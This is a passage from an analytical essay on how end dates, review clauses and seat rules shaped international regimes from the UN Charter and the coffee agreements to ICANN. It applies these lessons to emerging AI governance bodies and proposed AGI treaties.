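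The address registries asked their members for views on the second petition, received none in favour, and declined to support it (ASO's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026)). The rejection process ended on 10 June (Wheeler's *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period* (2026)).

Most of the groups in the Empowered Community seem to have accepted the delay or not to have cared much about it, so ALAC's defeats do not show that the community is powerless. In July 2026 it approved changes to the bylaws on oversight of the IANA functions, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026). But the board postponed the accountability review, which would examine the board's own conduct, for three years without losing any power. Before 2016, NTIA could at least have raised such a delay when the contract came up for renewal. The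 pause is better designed than the original duty in one respect, because it has a maximum length. After that, ICANN must restart the reviews one at a time unless the community and the board have agreed on new rules.

### The Internet Governance Forum

While the American contract was still in force, governments at the UN's 2005 World Summit on the Information Society agreed to set up the Internet Governance Forum. It held its first annual meeting in 2006 and had a five-year mandate. Governments, companies, engineers and civil society use it to discuss internet policy, but it cannot make binding rules or control the root zone file.

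The summit also called for "enhanced cooperation", which many governments understood to promise all states an equal role in internet policy. States have argued about that promise at later reviews. *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, dates the forum's renewals to 2010 and 2015.

| Decision | For supporters of the forum | For states that wanted a larger role for governments |
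|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A mandate of five years | A promise of enhanced cooperation |
| 2010 | Renewal until 2015 | Another end date |
| 2015 | Renewal until 2025 | A working group on enhanced cooperation and a further review in 2025 |
| 2025 | Permanent status and a plan for stable funding | A dialogue among governments at the forum and a further review in 2035 |

The concessions to governments were modest. The working group was supposed to recommend how to carry out enhanced cooperation, but the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) mentions only the group's work and no recommendations. The new dialogue among governments must be open to all the forum's other participants, so states did not gain a separate body where they could make policy alone.

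The Assembly adopted the text by consensus on 17 December 2025, despite procedural objections and disagreement over how far states should control internet policy (Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*). Many speakers had welcomed the permanent mandate earlier in the meeting, according to Digital Watch's *Morning session*.

Governments probably found it easy to accept a permanent forum because it has so little power. A government that dislikes the forum's discussions can ignore them, whereas a permanent American veto over the root zone file would have affected every country on the internet. Critics would also have gained very little by ending the forum, so threatening to withhold renewal never gave them much leverage. Over 20 years, they gained mainly a working group and a dialogue from that threat.

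A weak body with an end date may also struggle to raise money or keep staff, because it could close within a few years. The 2025 decision removed that uncertainty but did not settle how the forum would be funded. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to propose a sustainable source of money, and the forum's budget still has to go through the UN's normal procedures. States are due to assess progress at the 2035 review, and the forum will continue even if they cannot agree. Governments that want to weaken it before then can still oppose its funding.

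## What decided whether the clauses worked

The United States gave up a large part of its formal control over Intelsat in 1973 and over the internet's central registry in 2016, and it could have refused both times. In the other regimes in the table, the leading states mostly kept their privileges, won better terms or ended limits on their weapons.

| Regime | Device | Default outcome | Who could block a change | Relative power by the review date | Result |
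|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | A vote in 1955 on a review conference; rotating elected seats | The Charter continues | Any of the five permanent members | The United States and Soviet Union dominant; Britain and France weaker | No conference; the veto remains |
| NPT | A majority vote after 25 years on the treaty's duration | Unclear | No single state | The five nuclear powers still far ahead | The treaty became permanent |
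| Intelsat | An interim agreement with later talks | The interim terms continue | The United States | The United States ahead, but regional systems now feasible | American votes capped at 40 percent |
| Deep seabed | A review conference 15 years after mining begins | The rules continue | No single state | Industrial states still held the money and technology | Governments dropped the conference before it was due |
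| IAEA and OPCW | Seats reserved by technological rank | The seats and quotas continue | No single state | Nuclear technology more widespread | The IAEA mostly added seats; OPCW members voted Russia off the council |
| Iran deal and New START | Limits with end dates | The limits end | Any party could refuse an extension | China's arsenal much larger; Iran's programme first advanced, then bombed | The Iran deal collapsed early; New START lapsed |
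| Internet registry | A short-term American contract | The contract ends unless renewed | The United States, by renewing | American control intact, but its reputation damaged | The United States let the contract lapse |

Research on treaty design explains fairly well why governments write such clauses, but it explains less about why only some of them reduce the founders' control.

### Why states sign for a fixed term

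Governments negotiating an agreement may know that it will produce gains but not who will get most of them. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, models one solution, in which states sign for a limited time, learn from experience how the agreement divides the gains, and then renegotiate. Without the chance to renegotiate, a government that fears a bad result may hold out for better terms or refuse to sign.

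Suppose two states, Belmar and Corvin, share a fishery. If they agree on fishing zones, they will gain 100 units between them in each ten-year term. Nobody knows where the fish will settle, so the zones are equally likely to give Belmar 90 and Corvin 10 or the reverse. Each state would get 50 on average. But a decade with only 10 would ruin either state's fishing industry, so each government values this gamble no more highly than a guaranteed 35. Without an agreement, each would get 38.

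The zones never change under a permanent agreement, but a ten-year agreement lets them lapse once both states know where the fish are. Each state would get 38 if the new talks failed, so they have equal bargaining power, and an equal split of 50 each is a reasonable guess. Each state loses 4 by holding the talks, which leaves it with 46.

| Choice | First term | Second term | Total for each state |
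|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 38 | 38 | 76 |
| Permanent agreement | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Ten-year agreement, then new talks | 35 | 46 | 81 |

If the only choice were between a permanent agreement and none, both states would stay out. A ten-year agreement is worth 35 + (50 − *c*) to each state, where *c* is the amount that renegotiating takes off its payoff. That is better than a permanent agreement when *c* is below 15. It is also better than no agreement when *c* is below 9, so the end date then makes cooperation worthwhile. If *c* is 10, the ten-year agreement is worth 75 to each state, and both do best by not signing.

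A fixed term is also a poor choice when the split is fairly predictable. If the zones were sure to give one state 55 and the other 45, and each government valued an even chance of either at 49, a permanent agreement would be worth 98 to the two together and a ten-year one only 95.

Koremenos adds a complication she calls noise, meaning variation in results that the agreement did not cause. Corvin's poor catch, for example, might be due to storms rather than unfair zones. If the states still can't tell which after ten years, they will renegotiate without having learned anything, and their new zones may be as lopsided as the old ones. The second term would then be worth 35, minus 4 for the talks, and the total of 66 would be the worst of all.

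### How common fixed terms are

In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) tested this theory on a random sample from the United Nations' collection of treaties. She found that states use fixed terms more when they face more uncertainty or are more averse to risk, and less when such terms are more burdensome.

The later version of Koremenos's sample has 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004. According to her book *The Continent of International Law*, the typical agreement has a fixed term, and so do over 80 percent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (Koremenos and Hong, 2012) reports that the future consequences of cooperation were highly uncertain in 78 percent of economic agreements, 67 percent of environmental ones, 45 percent of security ones and 27 percent of human rights ones. The economic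 agreements fit the theory well. The environmental agreements fit it less well, because uncertainty was nearly as common there but fixed terms were much less common.

The book's opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, makes the stronger claim that when uncertainty is high, states need a fixed term to reach an agreement at all. The sample can't establish this directly because it contains only concluded agreements. The measure of uncertainty also depends partly on judgement. Koremenos used one group of coders for the treaty texts and another for the problems that states faced, so that knowing a treaty's end date wouldn't influence how anyone coded uncertainty. But negotiators often left no record of their worries, so the coders had to infer them from the history of the subject and the countries involved.

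*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) provides more direct evidence that states sign sooner when an agreement has a fixed term. In a random sample of agreements on different subjects, those without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those with one or with an otherwise short expected life. The theory behind this comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that states which expect to deal with each other for a long time find it easier to enforce an agreement but harder to reach one (summarised in Koremenos 2009, an earlier working paper also called *The Continent of International Law*). The longer they must live with the terms, the more a small advantage is worth holding out for. Some of the difference may instead arise because routine deals are probably both quick to negotiate and short-lived. But the NPT fits the pattern,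 because states were still bargaining over its duration six years after the talks began.

Cooperation can outlast a fixed-term agreement. The United States and Taiwan concluded four food agreements between 1957 and 1967, adjusting the products and quantities as their needs changed. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that researchers should therefore measure how long the cooperation lasts rather than how long each agreement does. She also points out that some permanent treaties last because they require little of their members.

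However, a series of short agreements can leave gaps between them. When START, an earlier American–Russian nuclear treaty, expired in 2009, the United States could no longer inspect Russian nuclear forces on site until New START took effect more than a year later.

### The coffee agreements

Koremenos's best illustration of lock-in is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962. It took effect provisionally among 37 countries on 1 July 1963 and had a five-year term (Bilder, *The International Coffee Agreement*). Each exporting country received a quota, which kept prices up by limiting supply, and importing countries helped to enforce the quotas. Because an exporter's quota also set its voting weight, permanent quotas would have fixed both market shares and votes.

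Brazil and Colombia, the dominant exporters of the time, wanted that. Many African countries were rapidly increasing their production and wanted flexibility. Koremenos thinks the two sides could not have settled this dispute unless the agreement had an end date. With an end date, each exporter could accept its quota for five years and then bargain for a new one. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent between the 1962 and 1983 agreements.

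The fixed term probably helped bring in the United States as well. The US government feared that unstable coffee prices would wreck Latin American economies and push them towards the Soviet Union. It was willing to depart from free trade for a while, but probably not permanently.

Brazil therefore lost more than a fifth of its original share while cooperation continued, and the shares were valuable. Igami (2015), in *Market Power in International Commodity Trade*, estimates that the quotas raised the coffee price 75 percent above its level under ordinary competition between exporters. The quotas moved about $12 billion a year from consumers to exporting countries until they lapsed in 1989.

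Scholars disagree about whether the agreements succeeded in other respects. Foli (1995), in *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability*, concludes that none of them kept prices stable for long. Pichop and Kemegue (2005), in *International Coffee Agreement*, blame the final breakdown on incomplete membership and conflicting aims. Koremenos views the agreements more favorably, comparing the series to treatment for a broken limb, which ends because the patient has recovered. She argues that by the end Latin American economies had diversified and the Cold War reason for the cartel had gone. Exporters that lost billions of dollars a year might not have agreed that they had recovered.

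### When one state expects to rise

In the coffee talks, each side could guess whether its bargaining power would rise or fall, but not by how much. *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (Koremenos 2002) presents an agreement's duration and renegotiation rules as ways to cope with such shifts. Expected shifts also change what each state wants from the agreement.

Suppose Belmar is building a larger fleet. Both governments expect that in the second term Belmar could catch 60 without an agreement, while Corvin could catch only 20. Cooperating would give them 100 in total, 20 more than they would have without an agreement. Splitting the extra 20 equally would give Belmar 70 and Corvin 30, minus 4 each for the talks.

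| Choice | Belmar's total | Corvin's total |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 98 | 58 |
| Permanent agreement | 70 | 70 |
| Ten-year agreement, then new talks | 101 | 61 |

Corvin would much prefer a permanent agreement, which would protect it after it fell behind. Belmar would never sign one on these terms. The ten-year agreement is the only one both would accept, although Corvin would know its position would get worse.

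*Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) argues that a rising state loses future bargaining power if it joins an agreement that is hard to leave, so it will often demand either a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out, such as a withdrawal clause or a sunset clause. In the fishery, for example, Belmar might accept permanent zones if they gave it far more fish.

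A deadline favours whichever state is stronger when it arrives, so it may not help the state that was weaker at the founding. The Europeans gained from reopening Intelsat's terms because their alternatives had improved since 1964.

### What states learn from investment treaties

Investment treaties give some independent evidence on renegotiation. They protect foreign investors and usually let a company take the host government to arbitration. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, argue that governments reopen these treaties when they learn of their legal and political consequences, mostly through cases brought by investors. Their data on renegotiated treaties strongly support this.

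This fits the learning in Koremenos's model, although the prompt was a lawsuit rather than a scheduled date. It suggests that a review will achieve more if members have learned from experience what they lose under the terms. The seabed negotiators tried to arrange this by setting the review for 15 years after the start of mining. But governments rewrote the rules before any commercial mining had begun, so experience with the mining system cannot explain the change.

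Power matters for investment treaties too. Wu (2024), who studies 473 of them, argues that capital-importing countries gain bargaining power when investors compete to enter their markets. Some can then seek reform by threatening to leave a treaty. Survival clauses weaken this threat, because a government that leaves must still protect existing investors. Huikuri and Shim (2025) note in *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability* that agreements differ in how long a state stays bound after it decides to withdraw.

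A long withdrawal process can outlast the government that wanted to leave. President Trump announced the first American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in June 2017. The agreement allowed no withdrawal in its first three years and then required a year's notice, so the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. The United States was out for 107 days before President Biden brought it back (Huikuri 2023). The same delay would also bind a state that wanted to escape unfair terms.

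### Testing the explanations against the cases

The default outcome, meaning what happened if the members did not act, explains many of the results in the table. Early members mostly kept their places where old terms continued unless the members changed them, as under the UN Charter and on the IAEA's Board. Where terms ended on their own, the party that benefited from them usually lost something, as when Comsat lost its management contract and Brazil lost part of its coffee quota.

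Intelsat's voting rules are the clearest exception, since the United States gave up its majority even though it would have continued by default. The registry contract is an awkward case because it had an end date, but the United States could extend it alone and did so for years. An end date offers little protection if the state that benefits from the terms can keep postponing it.

Veto rights only partly explain which clauses worked. No single state could veto the NPT's extension, the amendments a seabed review conference could have adopted, or the enlargement of the IAEA's Board. Yet the nuclear powers kept their status, the industrial states got better terms for mining, and the enlargement is still not in force. The United States could have vetoed Intelsat's new terms but accepted a large loss of votes. All five permanent members of the Security Council ratified its enlargement in 1965,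 although only China among them had voted for it. Their veto can probably block limits on the veto itself, but elsewhere the absence of a veto was not enough to bring change.

Shifts in power predicted states' gains better than their losses. West Germany, Italy and China received seats on the IAEA's Board as they grew more powerful, and Brazil's competitors received a larger share of the coffee quotas. But declining states tended to keep what they had unless the terms expired or followed a formula. Britain and France still have their vetoes even though they are far weaker relative to other states than in 1945, which is the result Corvin wanted from permanent zones.

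An explanation based on what each side could do without the agreement fits more of the cases than any of these. The United States needed other countries' ground stations and goodwill for Intelsat, so it made concessions. Non-nuclear states needed the NPT to restrain their neighbours, so most of them accepted a permanent treaty. Developing countries needed industrial states' money and companies for seabed mining, and they gave up the review conference. Brazil needed importers to police the coffee quotas, so it couldn't easily protect its old share by leaving the agreement.

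The IAEA's amendment does not fit this explanation well. It has stalled mainly because too few members have bothered to accept it and because of a dispute over Israel's regional group, not because a powerful state has a better alternative. The registry also fits poorly, because other governments had no easy substitute for it and could not have forced the United States to give up control of it. The American decision seems better explained by concern for the country's reputation and for a version of internet governance that other states would accept.

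How much a state loses by conceding may matter just as much, since the United States could keep using both Intelsat and the registry after it gave up control. These two explanations are hard to separate, because a state that loses little under new terms also has less reason to use its outside option.

Domestic politics affects the timing. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018), in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, model talks in which one government may lose the next election and its successor would start from the existing deal. That prospect can help or wreck the talks, depending on the parties' and voters' preferences. The American exit from the Iran deal and the extension of New START both followed a change of president. The model is useful for such cases, but much less so for the UN Charter, where the veto has stayed the same under governments of every kind.

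### How much the cases can show

Seven regimes are too few to separate this many explanations, and they are not independent of one another. The United States was a leading party or the main holdout in nearly all of them, and the five states with vetoes on the Security Council are also the five that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers. If American governments were unusually willing to give up control of commercial networks, that alone could explain both of the clearest successes.

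The outside-option explanation may look stronger in hindsight than it is, because readers can infer whether a state needed its partners from whether it conceded. The explanation is most convincing where there was evidence of dependence before the decision. It was already clear in 1964 that satellites needed foreign ground stations, and in 1995 that most NPT members had no nuclear arsenals. The explanation is less convincing for the seabed, where governments were guessing about an industry that did not yet exist.

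Koremenos criticised this kind of evidence in her 2009 paper, writing that until recently scholars in the field had little evidence except case studies, which they usually picked to suit their theories. To avoid picking convenient examples, she drew her own sample by listing the agreements in each subject area and putting them in random order. But her data mainly help explain what states write into agreements, and don't show whether the founders still held the same votes or quotas after the deadline had passed.

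Events within a single case are sometimes better evidence than a comparison between cases. Brazil's share of the coffee quotas fell in agreements that the members had to negotiate afresh, and China waited until the NPT was permanent before testing another nuclear device. In both cases the order of events suggests that the deadline itself had some effect, though Brazil's share might have fallen anyway as African production grew.

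The most important missing cases are the agreements that were never reached. Koremenos devotes an appendix of her book to this problem, which affects any study of ratified treaties. Some strong states have presumably walked away from talks because weaker ones insisted on an end date, and some weak states because they could not get one. A study of signed agreements will miss both, so it will tend to understate the risk that disagreement over an end date prevents a treaty.

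## Terms, seats and review dates in today's AI bodies

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments to discuss AI policy. The Assembly can decide in 2027 whether to continue both, but its resolution does not specify what happens if it makes no decision. No international body can yet stop a government or company from building an AI system, so the rules on terms and seats mostly affect who gives advice and who sets the agenda.

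### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel assesses existing research and publishes a yearly report that must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The Panel cannot cover military uses of AI. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

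The Secretary-General recommends 40 candidates from an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. The criteria are expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, and balance by region and gender. António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the first Panel.

The IAEA reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The Panel, by contrast, may have no more than two members of the same nationality, however advanced their country is. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports two members from the United States, which gives it 5 percent of the seats. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says the Panel's first report estimated that the country has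 about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

These rules make it hard for one country or company to dominate the Panel openly, but they leave some gaps.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| At most two members of one nationality | One country's citizens filling the Panel | Members of many nationalities could all work in the same country |
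| At most two members with one affiliation | One company or university filling the Panel | Several companies with similar interests could each supply two |
| Three-year terms | Appointments without an end date | The Assembly could reappoint the same people indefinitely |
| Disclosure of financial, professional and personal interests | Hidden conflicts of interest | No rule automatically excludes someone who has declared a conflict |

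The Secretary-General's control of the list also gives the Security Council's permanent members some indirect influence over the Panel, though they cannot veto its members. Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation, and any permanent member can veto a candidate for the post.

### The vote on the members

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the first list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States had asked for the vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting no. The American delegate called the Panel and the annual meeting a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly had created both by consensus less than six months earlier.

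Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it objected to an expert nominated by Russia. It said the expert had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine couldn't vote against that expert alone. OPCW members vote on each candidate for their Executive Council, and have been able to keep Russia off it. A single vote on the whole list protects individual experts from political campaigns, but it also makes a bad candidate harder to reject.

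All 40 terms end on the same day, 11 February 2029. The UN Security Council and the seabed Council stagger their elections, but the Panel could lose all its experienced members at once. The Assembly could avoid this by reappointing many of the same people, but the three-year term would then do little to spread influence.

### What happens if the Assembly does not decide

The Assembly created the Panel by an ordinary resolution, so it can change the Panel's rules by passing another one. Such a change needs no ratification, and no state can veto it. Legal lock-in is therefore much less of a danger than under the UN Charter. The greater weakness is what happens if the Assembly does not act.

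Under the resolution, the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference at its 82nd session, during a review of the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that governments adopted in 2024. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, dates that review to September 2027. Tanner and colleagues place it in May 2027, but the 82nd session does not open until September.

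If the Assembly makes no decision in 2027, the current members can presumably serve until their appointments end in February 2029. Supporters could argue that the Panel is permanent, because the resolution "establishes" it and limits only the members' terms. Opponents could answer that the resolution would not provide for a decision on continuation if the Panel continued by default. The supporters' reading seems to fit the wording slightly better, but it wouldn't help much in practice, because the Panel would have no members after February 2029 unless the Secretary-General proposed a new list and the Assembly approved it.

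A lapse would suit the United States, which opposes the Panel in its current form and has plenty of AI expertise. It would hurt countries that rely more on outside advice to judge what AI companies tell them. As in arms control, the end date could remove something that weaker states may want to keep. But opponents would need far more support than they had in February 2026 to defeat a new list in an open vote, so delay or a lack of money may be the greater risk.

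The Panel's funding is fragile. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to provide staff "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must publish. ITSO, the treaty body left over from Intelsat, shows how a funding dispute can weaken an organisation without changing anyone's vote. A donor could gain influence over the Panel in the same way, although publishing the contributions would make this easier to notice.

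### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Assembly created an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, alongside the Panel. It lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Every UN member can take part, and companies, researchers and civil society groups also attend.

For each Dialogue, the President of the General Assembly pairs a co-chair from a developing country with one from a richer country. The co-chairs identify the main topics and write the summary, so rotation spreads modest power over the agenda among countries. El Salvador and Estonia provided the co-chairs for 2026. Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will provide them for 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. No rule prevents a country from providing a co-chair again.

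The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that it drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The Panel presented its preliminary report, but its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the Panel's evidence.

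The main product of the meeting itself was a summary that the co-chairs published in September. It found four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI holds great promise for development, but governments must weigh its benefits against its risks.
- Unequal access to computing power, data and skills affects which countries can develop and govern AI.
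- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

A government could agree with all four without changing anything it does. The Center on International Cooperation also quotes the co-chairs as acknowledging that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The meeting may still have helped widen the agenda. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* credits it with bringing the concentration of power in a few technology companies, long a concern of civil society groups, into a high-level meeting of governments.

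The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs must also hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into the review in September. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the EIN Presswire press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). If only governments negotiate the common understandings, safety could rank lower than it would in an open discussion.

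The future of the Dialogue after 2027 is unclear. The resolution convenes it "annually" and gives no end date, but it specifies meetings only for 2026 and 2027. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July 2026 discussion thought the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more. More than 500 of the roughly 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting asked for the process to continue. Governments may find the Dialogue as easy to continue as the Internet Governance Forum, which also has no binding powers.

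### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, finalised its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The treaty requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI systems are designed, used and retired. The Council of Europe calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. States outside Europe can join, and Canada, Israel and Japan are among those that have signed.

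The convention has no end date and no fixed date for renegotiation. Article 23 creates a Conference of the Parties, in which every party has a place, so there are no council seats to rotate. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and consider amendments. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties requests it. Each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention.

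Amending the convention is much harder than calling a meeting. Under Article 28, the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member states, must approve a proposed change, and every party must then accept it. Any state that joins the convention could therefore block an amendment, including a small state such as Andorra or one with no vote in the committee, such as Canada or Japan. The convention is more rigid in this respect than the UN Charter, under which only five states can individually block an amendment.

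Leaving is easy by comparison, because Article 35 lets a party withdraw at any time, with effect after about three months. A state that dislikes the terms can therefore leave, but one that wants stronger terms has to persuade every other party or negotiate a separate treaty. The rules are much better at protecting parties from new duties they don't want than at protecting the public when existing duties become outdated.

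The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists signatures as late as 15 June but no date on which it takes effect for the EU, so the convention was probably not yet in force then.

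### China's organisation and the bilateral talks

Dissatisfied states can also set up their own forums. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Another five signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

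*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), the official announcement from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent organisation headquartered in Shanghai that will promote cooperation and global governance. It gives no voting rules, term limits or review date. Those details will largely determine how much influence China keeps as the organisation grows. Intelsat also began with rules that favoured its leading state, but its first agreement provided for new negotiations.

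The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which coordinates supply chains for AI and computer chips and had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. Some countries prefer not to choose between the two, including Kazakhstan, which joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Shanghai agreement in July.

In September 2026 the United States and China also announced a bilateral dialogue on AI. Rotating seats would make no sense with only two participants, and either government can end the dialogue by refusing to meet. Tanner and colleagues report the Panel's estimate that China has about 15 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, which brings the two countries' combined share to about 90 percent. The two governments could therefore settle important questions between themselves, and the other 191 UN members would have no vote on the terms or on whether to renew them.

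### If these bodies gained stronger powers

If governments later gave the UN's scientific panel the power to decide whether a new AI system was safe enough to release, the current rules would have very different effects.

A government or company that expected an unfavourable decision in 2028 could wait until all 40 terms ended and then lobby for friendlier members. If the Assembly replaced about 13 members a year, anyone trying to change a majority of the Panel would need at least two rounds of appointments. A limit on reappointment would also matter more, because members hoping for another term might avoid offending the governments that could give them one.

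The default outcome would also become a safety question. If nobody agreed on new members by February 2029, the Panel could make no decisions. That would stop every release if developers needed the Panel's approval. If they could proceed unless it objected, the deadlock would remove the check and benefit the leading developers.

The limit of two members per nationality is the most promising precedent for preventing institutional lock-in, but probably the hardest to keep. The United States voted against the Panel's list of members even though the Panel could only give advice. It would be much less likely to accept a body that could restrict its companies if its citizens held 5 percent of the seats. It would probably ask for a veto or a designated seat, as it did at the UN in 1945 and in the seabed talks.

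The Assembly could not easily impose such a body, since its resolutions generally do not bind states. Binding international limits on AI would need a treaty, and its negotiators could discard the Panel's rules and bargain over the seats again.

If governments make the Panel permanent in 2027 because it seems harmless, another risk is that they might later add powers one at a time without setting end dates. Critics would then have to win a vote to remove each power. The Assembly could reduce this risk by giving every new power its own term and requiring a vote to renew it, while letting the Panel's advisory work continue by default.

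## Proposed AI agreements with an end date or a later renegotiation

Researchers have drafted treaties that would go much further than the UN's advisory panel by limiting AI development or putting it under joint control, but they disagree about how long the terms should last. MacAskill and Hadshar, who proposed Intelsat as a model, want a joint AGI project to begin under temporary rules. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes ending limits on training after five years unless governments agree on what should follow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes limits with no end date, and warns that a superintelligence built too early could kill everyone.

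### Why a first AGI project might need temporary rules

MacAskill and Hadshar make their case in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that they present as work in progress. They think the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, even if nobody planned it:

1. If developers can make AGI reliably follow a set of principles, the project must choose those principles.
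2. The project's governing board would probably have the final say, so it would control the project's AI systems and their successors.
3. AGI might speed up AI research so much that the project soon had superintelligence.
4. The project could then gain a large enough lead to disarm other countries, stop rivals from building superintelligence and automate nearly the whole economy.

The third step is the most uncertain. Progress could hit bottlenecks, or competitors could catch up quickly. Forethought argues only that the evidence does not rule out a very fast, concentrated advance and that the stakes justify preparing for one.

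A government could probably take control of a private company that was becoming too powerful. A coalition of governments would be harder for outsiders to restrain, because it would have more military power and might include the whole supply chain for AI chips. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a coalition, because its members could resist one another if one became authoritarian. But the coalition's internal rules would matter more, since there might be nobody outside it who could correct them.

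They want those rules to be temporary because designing a good world government is very hard, and people could do it better later, after more thought and with help from advanced AI. In Koremenos's model, states renegotiate because they have learned how an agreement divides the gains. Under this proposal, they would also have better tools for designing the next agreement.

The note recommends fixed voting shares in the meantime. If votes followed population, a country might gain power by creating digital citizens or by using artificial wombs and robots to raise children. If each country had one vote, about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. Fixed shares avoid both problems, but Forethought concedes that they could become very disproportionate. Intelsat's later rules adjusted votes automatically as members' use of the network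 changed, whereas a project with fixed shares would depend on the renegotiation to correct any imbalance.

### The deadline in the draft treaty

MacAskill's draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" appears in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He expects many of the treaty's details to be wrong, but wants governments to have a concrete plan if political opinion suddenly shifts. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and China could join later. Members would need the organisation's approval to train any AI model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps computers perform.

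The treaty would be interim, and its members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. If AGI arrived in 2043, they would have only two years, and if it never arrived, they would still have to agree by 2045. The fixed date avoids a weakness of the deep seabed convention, whose review period could not start until commercial mining began.

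Members might still disagree about when AGI had arrived. The draft defines it as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. An expert committee would decide "if necessary", but the text does not specify who would appoint it. Appointing the committee is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably do it with its majority of the votes. A committee friendly to the United States could delay the start of the five-year period, but not the 2045 deadline.

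The draft commits members to making definitive arrangements by a deadline, but it does not specify what happens if they miss it or how many members must approve the new terms. It also has no withdrawal clause. Because the text sets no expiry date, the interim terms would more likely continue than lapse under general treaty law, although a member could argue that an "interim" treaty expires at its deadline. If the terms continued, the United States could keep its votes by refusing new ones, as Arden could in the sensor example.

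Automatic expiry would carry a different risk. It would end the members' duty to get approval for large training runs along with the American majority, unless they had moved that duty into another agreement. Members might then race to build more powerful AI once they were no longer under one country's control.

Forethought lists five aims for the project in rough order of importance, with political feasibility first and avoiding the lock-in of major decisions last. MacAskill presents the plan's potential to let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI" as a reason for the country to join. In return, the other founders would get some control over decisions that the United States might otherwise make alone.

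### What the votes would allow

Votes would follow equity, meaning ownership shares in the project.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally and half by population |
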